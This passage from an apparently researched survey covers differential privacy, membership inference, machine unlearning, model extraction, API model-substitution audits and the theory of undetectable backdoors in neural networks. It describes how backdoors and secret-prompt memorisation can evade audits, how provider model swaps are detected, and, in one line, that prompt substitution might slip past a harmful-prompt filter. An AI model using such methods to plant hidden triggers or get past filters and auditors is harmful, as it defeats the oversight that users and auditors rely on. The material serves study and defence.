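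Suppose a tester can distinguish, with advantage ½, a model trained on a million real records from one trained on noise. If we replace the records with noise one at a time, some replacement must give the tester an advantage of at least one in two million. By the bound above, ε must then be at least about one in a million, or 1/*n* for *n* records. The argument also holds if we consider only efficient testers.

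Repeated records get weaker protection for the same reason. If a record appears *k* times, replacing all its copies takes *k* steps, so the simplest bound uses *k*ε in place of ε. Che and colleagues show that this bound is slightly too high and derive the exact limit. For two copies at ε = 1, the exact limit is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, while the simple bound gives 0.76.

### When only efficient testers matter

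Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational differential privacy*, require the guarantee to hold only against efficient testers. In one version, every efficient tester D must satisfy

Pr[D(A(S)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[D(A(S′)) = 1] + negligible

for any two datasets that differ in one record. Another version requires a simulator, a procedure with ordinary differential privacy whose outputs no efficient tester can tell from A's. The simulator version implies the other one, but when Adam Groce, Jonathan Katz and Arkady Yerukhimovich wrote *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy* in 2011, nobody knew whether the converse was true.

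Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of its patients along with an encryption of all their records, and then destroys the key. Someone with unlimited time could try every key until readable records appeared, so the release isn't differentially private in the ordinary sense. But it meets both computational versions of the definition, because no efficient tester can tell the encrypted records from an encryption of zeros.

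The encryption in this example serves no purpose, but the weaker definition can make results much more accurate when two parties hold the data. Suppose two hospitals each have a list with one bit for each of a million people, and want to know the Hamming distance between the lists, which is the number of people for whom they disagree. If both hospitals trusted a third party with their lists, it could compute the distance and add noise. Changing one bit changes the distance by only 1, so noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 is enough for ε = 1.1.

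Without a trusted party, the first hospital could flip each of its bits with probability ¼ before sending the list to the second. The second can correct for the flips on average, but its estimate has a standard deviation of about 870, which grows as the square root of the list's length. McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, in *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy*, proved that no protocol can have a much smaller error under the ordinary definition. Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy*, explain that the computational definition avoids this limit. Cryptographic protocols let the hospitals jointly carry out the trusted party's calculation while revealing only its result to efficient testers, so the error can be as small as with a trusted party.

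When a model is trained, one organisation usually holds all the data and publishes a result. In this setting, limiting the tester to efficient computation often gains nothing. If the result is a count between zero and a million, an efficient tester can store any set of counts in a table and check whether the result is in it. The computational guarantee therefore covers every set R in the original definition, so the result is differentially private in the ordinary sense, with a negligible δ. Groce and his co-authors proved more generally that for results made up of a fixed number of real values, the computational definition allows roughly the same accuracy as the ordinary one.

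A model's weights are a much longer output, so that theorem doesn't cover them. *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) constructs a task for a single data holder that is possible only under the computational definition. But the task is artificial, and the proof needs strong assumptions, including a form of obfuscation stronger than indistinguishability obfuscation.

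### Membership tests on language models

Researchers often measure membership tests by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Many early results on language models looked impressive because the non-members came from a different distribution than the members. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on that benchmark.

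In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing models partway through training. The training data is in random order, so text from before and after a given point has the same distribution, but the model has seen only the earlier text. They ran six published attacks on Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

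These attacks used no reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out how much reference models help. They trained each model on a random half of a dataset, and the attack compared its target with 128 other models. For models of 10 million to a billion parameters, trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb), the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.753 after one pass over a smaller dataset of about a million texts, and another reached 0.797 after ten passes over a full-sized dataset.

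Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to playing the membership game on a real training run. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), but replaced a small part of the data with documents of their own. To choose which documents to insert, they formed 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair by coin flip. They used AI2's released model, trained on the same data apart from the replacements, as the reference.

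For the 4,832 pairs of new documents that the model saw at most once, training on a document made each of its tokens about 2.2% more likely on average, compared with the document left out. The test ranked the two documents correctly in 85% of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that the AUC was only 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test identified 3.8% of members. At that rate, if one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged would be non-members.

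Short, formulaic text was easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at the same false positive rate. Repetition also made text easier to detect, with the test catching 6% of arXiv papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the second figure comes from only about 100 pairs. The effect faded as training continued, and papers and posts inserted near the start of the run had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end.

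No outsider would have a reference model that matched the target this closely. The AUC fell only to 0.745 when the reference was another AI2 model trained on the same data in a different order, but without any reference model the best test reached 0.566.

Collections are much easier to identify than single documents, for the same reason that many flips expose a slightly unfair coin. The average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. Over 13 pairs, that average is 0.71 × √13, or about 2.6, standard errors from zero, which is enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But an author or publisher would need suitable documents that the model was not trained on for comparison. Training on many arXiv papers also raised the probability the model gave to other arXiv papers, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of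 training on a particular paper. A publisher that compared its papers with unrelated text could easily mistake the effect of training on similar papers for evidence that the model was trained on its own.

### A language model with a privacy guarantee

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is to limit how far any one example can move the weights at each step and then add random noise to the combined update. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained entirely with this method. For each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the guarantee compares training on that sequence with training on a blank in its place, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

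A tester's advantage at detecting one sequence can therefore be as high as 0.76. At a false positive rate of 1%, a test can detect at most e² × 1%, or 7.4%, of the sequences. The main test on OLMo detected only 3.8% of members even though the model was trained without this protection, so a limit of 7.4% would matter mainly for easier targets such as the StackExchange posts. However, the limit applies to every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

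To measure memorisation, Google gave its differentially private model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly. It never did, while all the compared Gemma models trained without differential privacy did so at a detectable rate. If the passages were independent, zero cases in a million would mean the true rate is very likely below three in a million.

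The bound of 0.76 is compatible with a measured rate of zero because recognising a passage that one already has is much easier than making the model produce it. Hayes and colleagues found the same difference without differential privacy. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were members, but extracting even the easiest of these with a 90% chance of success would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. A privacy guarantee of ε = 2 implies very little extraction of a 50-token passage that is hard to guess, because e² times a tiny probability is still tiny.

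The formal guarantee covers individual sequences, so it is weaker for a document that appears in several. The measurement partly makes up for this. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For seven copies at ε = 2, Che and colleagues' exact limit on advantage is above 0.999, which guarantees almost nothing. A document longer than 1,024 tokens also spans several sequences.

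Privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B and 6% for GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. According to Google, VaultGemma's average usefulness is close to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of the models' writing. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B averaged 50.4%. Gemma 3 has a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

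### Removing a record afterwards

People sometimes have a legal right to withdraw their data after a company has trained a model on it. The company can delete the data from its files, but the model may still reflect it. Machine unlearning aims to change the model so that it no longer does.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives the usual formal standard for unlearning. Unlearning is exact if the altered model has the same distribution as a model retrained from scratch without the record, and approximate if the two distributions are close. A differentially private model already meets an approximate standard for one record, because training with and without that record gives similar distributions, so the owner could leave the weights unchanged. But the guarantee weakens with each deletion request. At ε = 2, after five requests, the probability of a given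 outcome may differ between the two distributions by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Retraining meets the exact standard but takes a lot of computation. One way to reduce this is to divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one model. Faster methods adjust the existing weights directly, for instance by subtracting the updates that came from the record, but it is harder to say what they guarantee.

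A company could try to prove that it had deleted a record by showing that a membership test no longer detects it. This is weak evidence, because most tests miss most records that are still there. The company could also cheat. Che and colleagues built versions of billion-parameter models that returned a text word for word in response to one secret prompt, while the standard audits they tried found nothing. Many audits measure only how well the model predicts the text from its beginning, and a model can pass all of these and still be able to reproduce the text.

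In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise the more basic objection that training with and without a record can produce identical weights. Networks learn from small batches of records, and each step depends only on the batch's average gradient, the direction in which its records would move the weights. Suppose for simplicity that each gradient is a single number. A batch with gradients 1 and 5 has the same average as one with gradients 2 and 4, so both move the weights by the same amount. If someone wants their record removed and it is the one with gradient 5, the model's owner could claim to have used the other batch.

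Thudi and colleagues showed on standard models and datasets that an owner can find substitute batches that leave out a given record but reproduce the original training steps almost exactly, which they call forging. Even a complete training log wouldn't expose the fraud. An auditor who repeats the logged steps has to accept small differences in how hardware rounds numbers, and the forged steps can fall within that tolerance. The owner could then "unlearn" the record without changing the model.

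The objection defeats any definition that requires only that the weights could have come from training without the record. It is weaker against the definition that compares distributions, because a distribution is a property of a procedure, not of a single file of weights. But an auditor who receives only one file can't tell from it which procedure the owner ran. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* also says that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a condition on the model's outputs that an auditor can test statistically.

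Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine the unlearning procedure instead. The model's owner would need to use a method that provably removes a record's influence, and provide evidence of having run it correctly. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a cryptographic proof shows that a particular program ran on particular inputs. If the owner commits to the reduced dataset before retraining, such a proof could show that the new weights came from that dataset. The auditor would still have to check that the dataset contains no other copy of the record and that the owner actually uses the new model.

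## What do a model's answers reveal about the model behind them?

Someone who wants to check which model a company uses can often only send the model questions and read its answers. The answers may let the tester reconstruct the model, which means building a program that gives the same answers to new questions. They may also let the tester identify the model, which means showing which of two models is answering.

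A tester can sometimes easily identify the model behind a service even when it can't reconstruct that model. Suppose a service computes one of two pseudorandom functions with one-bit outputs, and the tester can query a labelled copy of each. On 100 inputs, the service's answers will match the right copy every time and the wrong copy about 50 times. But no efficient tester can use those answers to predict the function's value at a new input noticeably better than by guessing.

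Linear functions are the opposite extreme. If *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d, setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 reveals one weight, so *d* queries reveal the whole function. Real networks fall between these extremes.

### Recovering a network from its bends

Most published recovery methods are for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is therefore linear except where a unit switches on or off, and an attacker can find these places by moving along a line of inputs and looking for bends in the output.

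Suppose a first-layer unit computes max(0, 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 1) and the network multiplies the result by 2. When the unit switches on, the output's slope changes by 6 in the direction of *x*₁ and by −4 in the direction of *x*₂. These changes give the ratio of the weights, 3 to −2, and the place where they occur gives the constant. The scale doesn't matter, because doubling the unit's weights and constant and halving the multiplier leaves the function unchanged. An attacker who knows one layer can work out what the next layer receives and repeat the process.

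A bend doesn't show on which side the unit is active, because max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) change slope by the same amount at the same place. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 100 units would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but later researchers found polynomial-time methods for recovering them.

The task is harder if the network returns only a label, such as "cat". Researchers presented a polynomial-time attack for this case at Eurocrypt 2025. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a single unit that is almost always active can stop it. The straightforward way to recover such a unit's weights is to observe it switching off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose combining information across layers to get around this. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports a method that finds every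 unit's sign exactly in polynomial time from labels alone, though this is a different problem from observing a unit switch off. Attackers also usually need to know how many layers and units the network has, a requirement that *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove.

These attacks are consistent with the earlier proofs that some networks are hard to learn even with queries, because the attacks target networks that were not designed to resist them.

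### The last layer of a language model

Attacks on commercial language models have recovered much less. To predict the next token, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities. The last layer produces the logits by multiplying a hidden list of numbers by a fixed matrix. If the hidden list has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 lists. An attacker who collects the logits for 3,000 prompts will find only 2,048 linearly independent lists among them. This number, the rank of the collected data, is the size of the hidden list. The same data determine the matrix, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the outputs.

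In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the exact hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. The earlier layers remained unknown.

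A company can make its model harder to extract by revealing fewer output probabilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) studies what an attacker can still infer when a service shows only the probabilities of the *K* most likely tokens.

### Low rank over longer texts

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar low-rank pattern that extends beyond the next token. It appears in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every continuation paired with a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after that beginning and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the table has rank *d*, the row for any beginning is a weighted sum of the rows for *d* fixed beginnings. The shape of the last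 layer doesn't explain the low rank, because it restricts only one next token at a time.

The full table is too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues examined parts of it with up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, using five open models with one to seven billion parameters. A table's singular values measure how much each successive component contributes to it. The *i*-th value shrank roughly as *i*^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most tables (0.536 for OLMo-7b). When α is above ½, for any chosen accuracy a fixed rank is enough however large the table is, but when α is below ½, the required rank grows with the table. For an untrained copy of OLMo-1b, α was only about 0.374, so the structure comes from training. Applying this pattern to the full table is an extrapolation, but it is supported by how little α changed with the size of the part they examined.

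They also used the pattern to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of nonsense prompts, made by shuffling tokens, and then wrote a continuation while querying the model only on the nonsense prompts. Over 15 tokens, the resulting predictions were closer to the model's real ones than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were. This method might get around a filter that blocks harmful prompts, but to find the weights they first had to query the model on the target prompt itself, followed by nonsense.

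### What the learning theorem covers

Golowich and colleagues prove that an efficient learner can use logit queries to closely imitate any model whose logit rank is exactly *d*. Each query returns the next-token logits after a text the learner chooses. The number of queries is polynomial in *d*, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted total variation distance between the imitation's texts and the model's. Without queries, this would be infeasible because even models of rank 2 can encode the problem of learning parity with noise.

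Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), extends the theorem to models whose rank is only approximately low. The learner keeps a list of basis beginnings and a list of test continuations. For each text it draws from the model, it looks for a weighted sum of basis rows that matches the text's logits on the test continuations, then checks the same sum on fresh continuations. If a check fails, the learner adds the failing continuation to its tests and starts again. Each failure adds a direction that the earlier tests missed, so in *d* dimensions there can be only about *d* failures for each position in the text. The learner solves for the weights at all positions together, because weights computed one token at a time could grow exponentially.

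If a model met the theorem's conditions, it couldn't contain a pseudorandom function that influenced a large share of its text, because the learner would then be able to predict that function. But there are several reasons why the theorem doesn't give a practical way to copy a commercial model:

- The approximation has to be much better than the measured one. The theorem needs an error of at most 1/*d*ᶜ for a large constant *c*, whereas the error measured on OLMo2-1b fell only as about 1/*d*^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank.
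- The bound on the number of queries is enormous. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, it is *T*¹³*d*⁴*V*⁴/ε⁴ for texts of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*. For *T* = 20, *d* = 100, *V* = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁴⁹.
- The learner needs logits. A service that returns only text forces it to estimate them by repeated sampling, which takes about e^(2λ)*V*/ε² samples per query if the logits lie between −λ and λ and ε is now the permitted error in each. For λ = 10 and the other values above, this is about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples.
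- The result is an imitation of the model's typical text. It doesn't reveal the weights, and it may be completely wrong about behaviour that appears in less than a fraction ε of texts.

In a small demonstration, a simplified version of the algorithm learned from an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The copy produced readable sentences that didn't quite make sense, including one about a baby bear who "looked down the newspaper".

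### Is this the advertised model?

A customer who pays for a particular model usually wants to know whether the provider is really running it. Many companies sell access to the same openly released models, and a provider can save money by quantizing the weights (storing them with fewer bits) or by running a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a two-sample test. An auditor collects completions from the published weights and from the provider for the same prompts, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

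Their test measures a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *k*(*y*, *y*′) be the number of positions at which two completions have the same token. For the reference distribution P and the provider's distribution Q, the distance is

MMD(P, Q) = average *k* within P + average *k* within Q − 2 × average *k* between P and Q.

Suppose each answer is either "yes" or "no", and P gives "yes" 70% of the time while Q gives it 50% of the time. Two answers from P match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from Q match with probability 0.5, as do one answer from P and one from Q. The distance is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. The auditor can test whether an estimated distance is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the completions between the two sets and recomputing the distance.

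This measure compares each position separately, so it misses some differences. If P always writes "AA" or "BB" and Q always writes "AB" or "BA", with equal probabilities, the distance is zero. Counting only exact matches between whole completions would detect this difference, but long completions almost never repeat in a small sample. In simulations, counting matching positions needed the fewest samples.

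Those simulations used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and completions of 50 tokens. With an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, here with a false alarm rate of 5%. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, but better at detecting the replacement of one model with another. Even when it compared only characters, it always detected the replacement unless both models came from the Llama family, in which case power could fall to about 75%.

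Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than $1. The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A failure doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model or that the answers are worse, since a wrongly implemented sampling setting can also change the distribution of answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, but according to the paper, the company didn't know the results before publication.

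Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the auditor may have collected too few samples to detect a difference. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests that start from the opposite assumption, that the two distributions are at least a chosen distance apart. The auditor concludes that they are closer than that only if the data provide enough evidence against this assumption.

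### Catching substitutions

Newer tests get more information from each answer by using the reference model's probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requests one completion per prompt from the provider and typically generates 100 from a local copy of the reference model. It ranks the provider's answer among the local ones by its likelihood under the reference model. If the provider runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor share the random seed used for sampling, so the auditor can check individual outputs against what the reference model would have generated with that seed, instead of comparing distributions.

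Honest providers' outputs also differ slightly because of hardware, software and sampling settings. A test therefore needs to allow for a range of acceptable distributions, because comparing a provider with only one may wrongly flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for an overall difference in sampling temperature, then counts how many answers remain unusual compared with a range of legitimate set-ups. Its false alarm rate stayed within the permitted limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested. With a few hundred test requests, costing cents, it also detected providers that sent only 10% of requests to a different model.

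*KBF* (2026) tests whether resellers that claim to pass requests on to a well-known model actually do so. It fingerprints a model using questions at the boundary of the model's knowledge. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

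### How small a difference can a tester find?

If a provider replaces the model on 10% of requests and every replaced answer is unmistakable, 29 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Answers from two language models usually overlap, so real tests need hundreds of requests. If the provider replaces the model on only 1% of requests, a tester needs about ten times as many when replaced answers are unmistakable. The increase is about a hundredfold when the tester has to detect a slight excess of unusual answers, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the size of that excess. A test that needs 300 requests at 10% might then need 30,000.

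These figures assume that the difference shows up on the tester's prompts. Suppose a provider's model differs from the published one on a single yes-or-no question, answering "yes" 60% of the time instead of 50%. A tester who knows the question must ask it about 155 times for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A tester who knows only that it is one of 1,000 questions must check them all, and needs stronger evidence on each because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. This takes about 560 repetitions per question, or 560,000 queries in total, 3,600 times as many.

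If two deterministic models differ on one prompt in a million, a tester who knows such a prompt can tell them apart with one query to each model, while a tester who picks prompts at random needs about 700,000 queries to each for an even chance of finding a difference. This gap can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Someone who plants a difference on purpose can make it so rare that random queries will practically never find it.

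A tester who doesn't know which inputs to check can use outside help, provided the tester doesn't have to trust any one helper. A talk in MIT's reading group on machine learning and cryptography described refereed learning, in which a tester chooses the more accurate of two models with the help of two competing advisers, only one of whom is honest. In the simplest case, the models disagree on a single input. The honest adviser can name that input, and the tester can confirm the disagreement by querying both models, then look up the correct answer to see which model is better. In the general protocol, the tester also looks up only one correct answer, and thechosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. With a single adviser, who might be dishonest and hide the disagreement, the tester would have to look up the correct answer for almost every possible input to do as well.

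## Can an auditor tell a tampered model from an honest one?

Testing a model on random inputs estimates how often it fails, but can easily miss a rare fault. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An auditor would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance. A million tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is very likely below three in a million, so a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

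These figures assume that users' inputs resemble the test inputs. That assumption fails when someone knows where the fault is, because they can submit the same bad input every time, however rare it is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. It could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

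### What "undetectable" means for a backdoor

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which takes data and returns a classifier with outputs 1 and −1. A backdoor consists of two efficient procedures. The first, Backdoor, takes the same data and returns a classifier *h* together with a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which

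*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the models that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The definition has two forms, one where the distinguisher can only query the model and one where it has full access to it. In both, the distinguisher may know everything about how Backdoor works except the key and the procedure's random choices.

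An undetectably tampered model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data. The bank's accuracy check can still show whether the model is any good, but provides no evidence about backdoors of this kind.

### Query access: the auditor would have to forge a signature

The query-access theorem uses digital signatures. A signer signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, any efficient procedure has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature on a new message, even when given signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

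Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, any training procedure can be backdoored in a way that queries cannot detect. The tampered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce.

Suppose an auditor could tell the two models apart by queries with advantage 0.1. The models give the same answers until a query contains a valid signature, so the auditor must submit such a query with probability at least 0.1. Checking signatures requires no secret, so a forger who has only the public key can build the tampered model, use it to answer the auditor's queries, and search those queries for a valid signature. With probability at least 0.1, the forger will find one and break the signature scheme. If the scheme is secure, the auditor's advantage must therefore be negligible.

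The same reasoning proves the stronger result that no efficient auditor can find an input on which the tampered model differs from the original, even with the tampered model's complete code. The auditor may still recognise that the code checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this. The auditor would then have good reason to suspect a backdoor but couldn't demonstrate it. Examples of past abuse wouldn't help the auditor produce new ones, since each would require a new signature.

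Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't automatically hide the signature check from someone reading the code, because the original and tampered models differ on some inputs.

### Full access: the auditor would have to solve a lattice problem

The theorem for full access covers fewer training procedures. It applies to random feature learning, in which the network's first layer keeps fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a secret pattern instead of the usual bell curve. Knowledge of the pattern serves as the key.

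Telling the two kinds of random numbers apart is a real-number version of the learning with errors problem. A solver could use the given numbers as a network's first layer, train the output layer honestly and show the result to the auditor. The network is honest if the numbers came from the bell curve and tampered if they contain the pattern, so an auditor who could tell the networks apart could also tell the numbers apart. Earlier work had shown that this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. The theorem therefore assumes that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

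Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Its proof depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a large clique hidden in a random graph. Existing detection methods that look for unusual directions in a model's internal data would fail on both backdoors unless they solved the underlying problem.

These backdoors are easier to copy than the one based on signatures, because anyone who sees a single input with and without the trigger can use the backdoor on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both undetectable with full access and impossible to copy in this way.

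### Which robustness certifiers this rules out

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model give a different, wrong answer. A model is robust up to a certain distance if no change within that distance has this effect. A certifier examines a model and decides whether to approve it as robust.

Suppose an honest training procedure always produces models that are robust to input changes up to a certain size, but an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor that works with changes within that limit. Every input to a tampered model then has an adversarial example. An efficient certifier that approves 90% of the honest models must approve tampered models at almost exactly the same rate, because otherwise its decisions would distinguish the two kinds. Every approval of a tampered model would be wrong. An efficient certifier that never wrongly approves a model must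 therefore reject nearly all the honest ones.

The argument therefore rules out efficient certifiers that approve a noticeable share of honest models and almost never approve tampered ones. If the certifier can only query the model, the argument applies to every robust training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. If the certifier can read the weights, the argument applies only to procedures for which someone has found a backdoor that is undetectable with full access.

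Several kinds of certifier escape the argument:

- A certifier with unlimited time could search every possible small change.
- A certifier could restrict itself to changes smaller than the backdoor needs.
- A certifier could also check how the trainer chose the random numbers, which is information that the finished model doesn't contain.

When a method proves that a model is robust, the proof is still valid. But where the argument applies, such methods will fail to find a proof for almost any honest model.

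Failing to find adversarial examples does not prove that a model is robust. If someone adds the signature backdoor to a robust model, every input has an adversarial example, but no efficient search can find one, even with access to the weights. A security team that searched for a year and found nothing could not tell from that result whether the model was backdoored or honest.

The barrier for certifiers with full access is weaker than it first appeared. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that, for the backdoor based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same search must also succeed on honest networks of this type, because otherwise it would distinguish them from tampered ones. So the honest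 networks weren't robust either, and a certifier would have been right to reject them. The proof that the tampering is undetectable still holds, but the argument about certification with full access requires a backdoor for a training procedure whose honest models are robust.

### When unlimited computation doesn't help

An auditor with unlimited computing time could defeat either of the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, by forging signatures or by finding the secret pattern. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that makes the distributions of tampered and honest models' weights close in total variation distance, so no test of the weights can reliably tell the models apart, however long it runs.

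The backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce another that differs from it considerably but receives almost the same output. A system that recognises faces by comparing a network's outputs might then treat two different images as a match. The first layer of these networks compresses *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *n*, so almost every honest network also has many pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs. However, if standard lattice problems are hard, no efficient procedure can find such a pair from the weights. The dishonest trainer chooses the weights and a secret change to the input together, so that the change has almost no effect on the output.

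Similarly, if two people each multiply two large random primes, and one keeps the primes while the other throws them away, their products have exactly the same distribution. Anyone with unlimited computing time can factor a product, but the factors won't show whether the person who made it still knows them. In both honest and tampered networks, an auditor with unlimited computing time can likewise find changes that barely affect the output, but the weights contain almost no evidence of whether the trainer knows such a change.

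They do contain a little evidence, because the dishonest procedure slightly favours weights that allow more such changes. Suppose half of all honest networks allowed 90 suitable changes and the other half 110. The dishonest procedure would pick networks in proportion to these numbers, so 45% of its networks would be of the first type and 55% of the second. The total variation distance would be 0.05. Most of the proof consists of showing that the number of suitable changes, N, varies little from one honest network to another. The distance is at most

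√(½ ln(E[N²] / E[N]²)),

which is about 0.07 in this example.

For the actual construction, the distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses *n* = 1,000,000 numbers to *m* = 100, this bound is 0.01. An auditor who is equally likely to receive an honest or a tampered network would then be right at most 50.5% of the time.

This is weaker than strict statistical indistinguishability, because √(*m*/*n*) shrinks too slowly to be negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size. As with the slightly unfair coin, an auditor can accumulate evidence over many samples, but at a distance of 0.01 this would take on the order of 10,000 independently trained networks from the same source, so the method doesn't work for an auditor who has to judge one network.

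The trainer could also reveal the secret for an honest purpose, as evidence of having trained the model, because nobody else can efficiently find a change that has so little effect.

### Which real models the theorems cover

Bogdanov and colleagues extend full-access backdoors to networks with many layers, but only under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays unchanged during training. The remaining layers must not enlarge small differences between inputs too much or shrink large ones too much. This rules out further compression, which ordinary classifiers usually need to reduce many numbers to a few categories. Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

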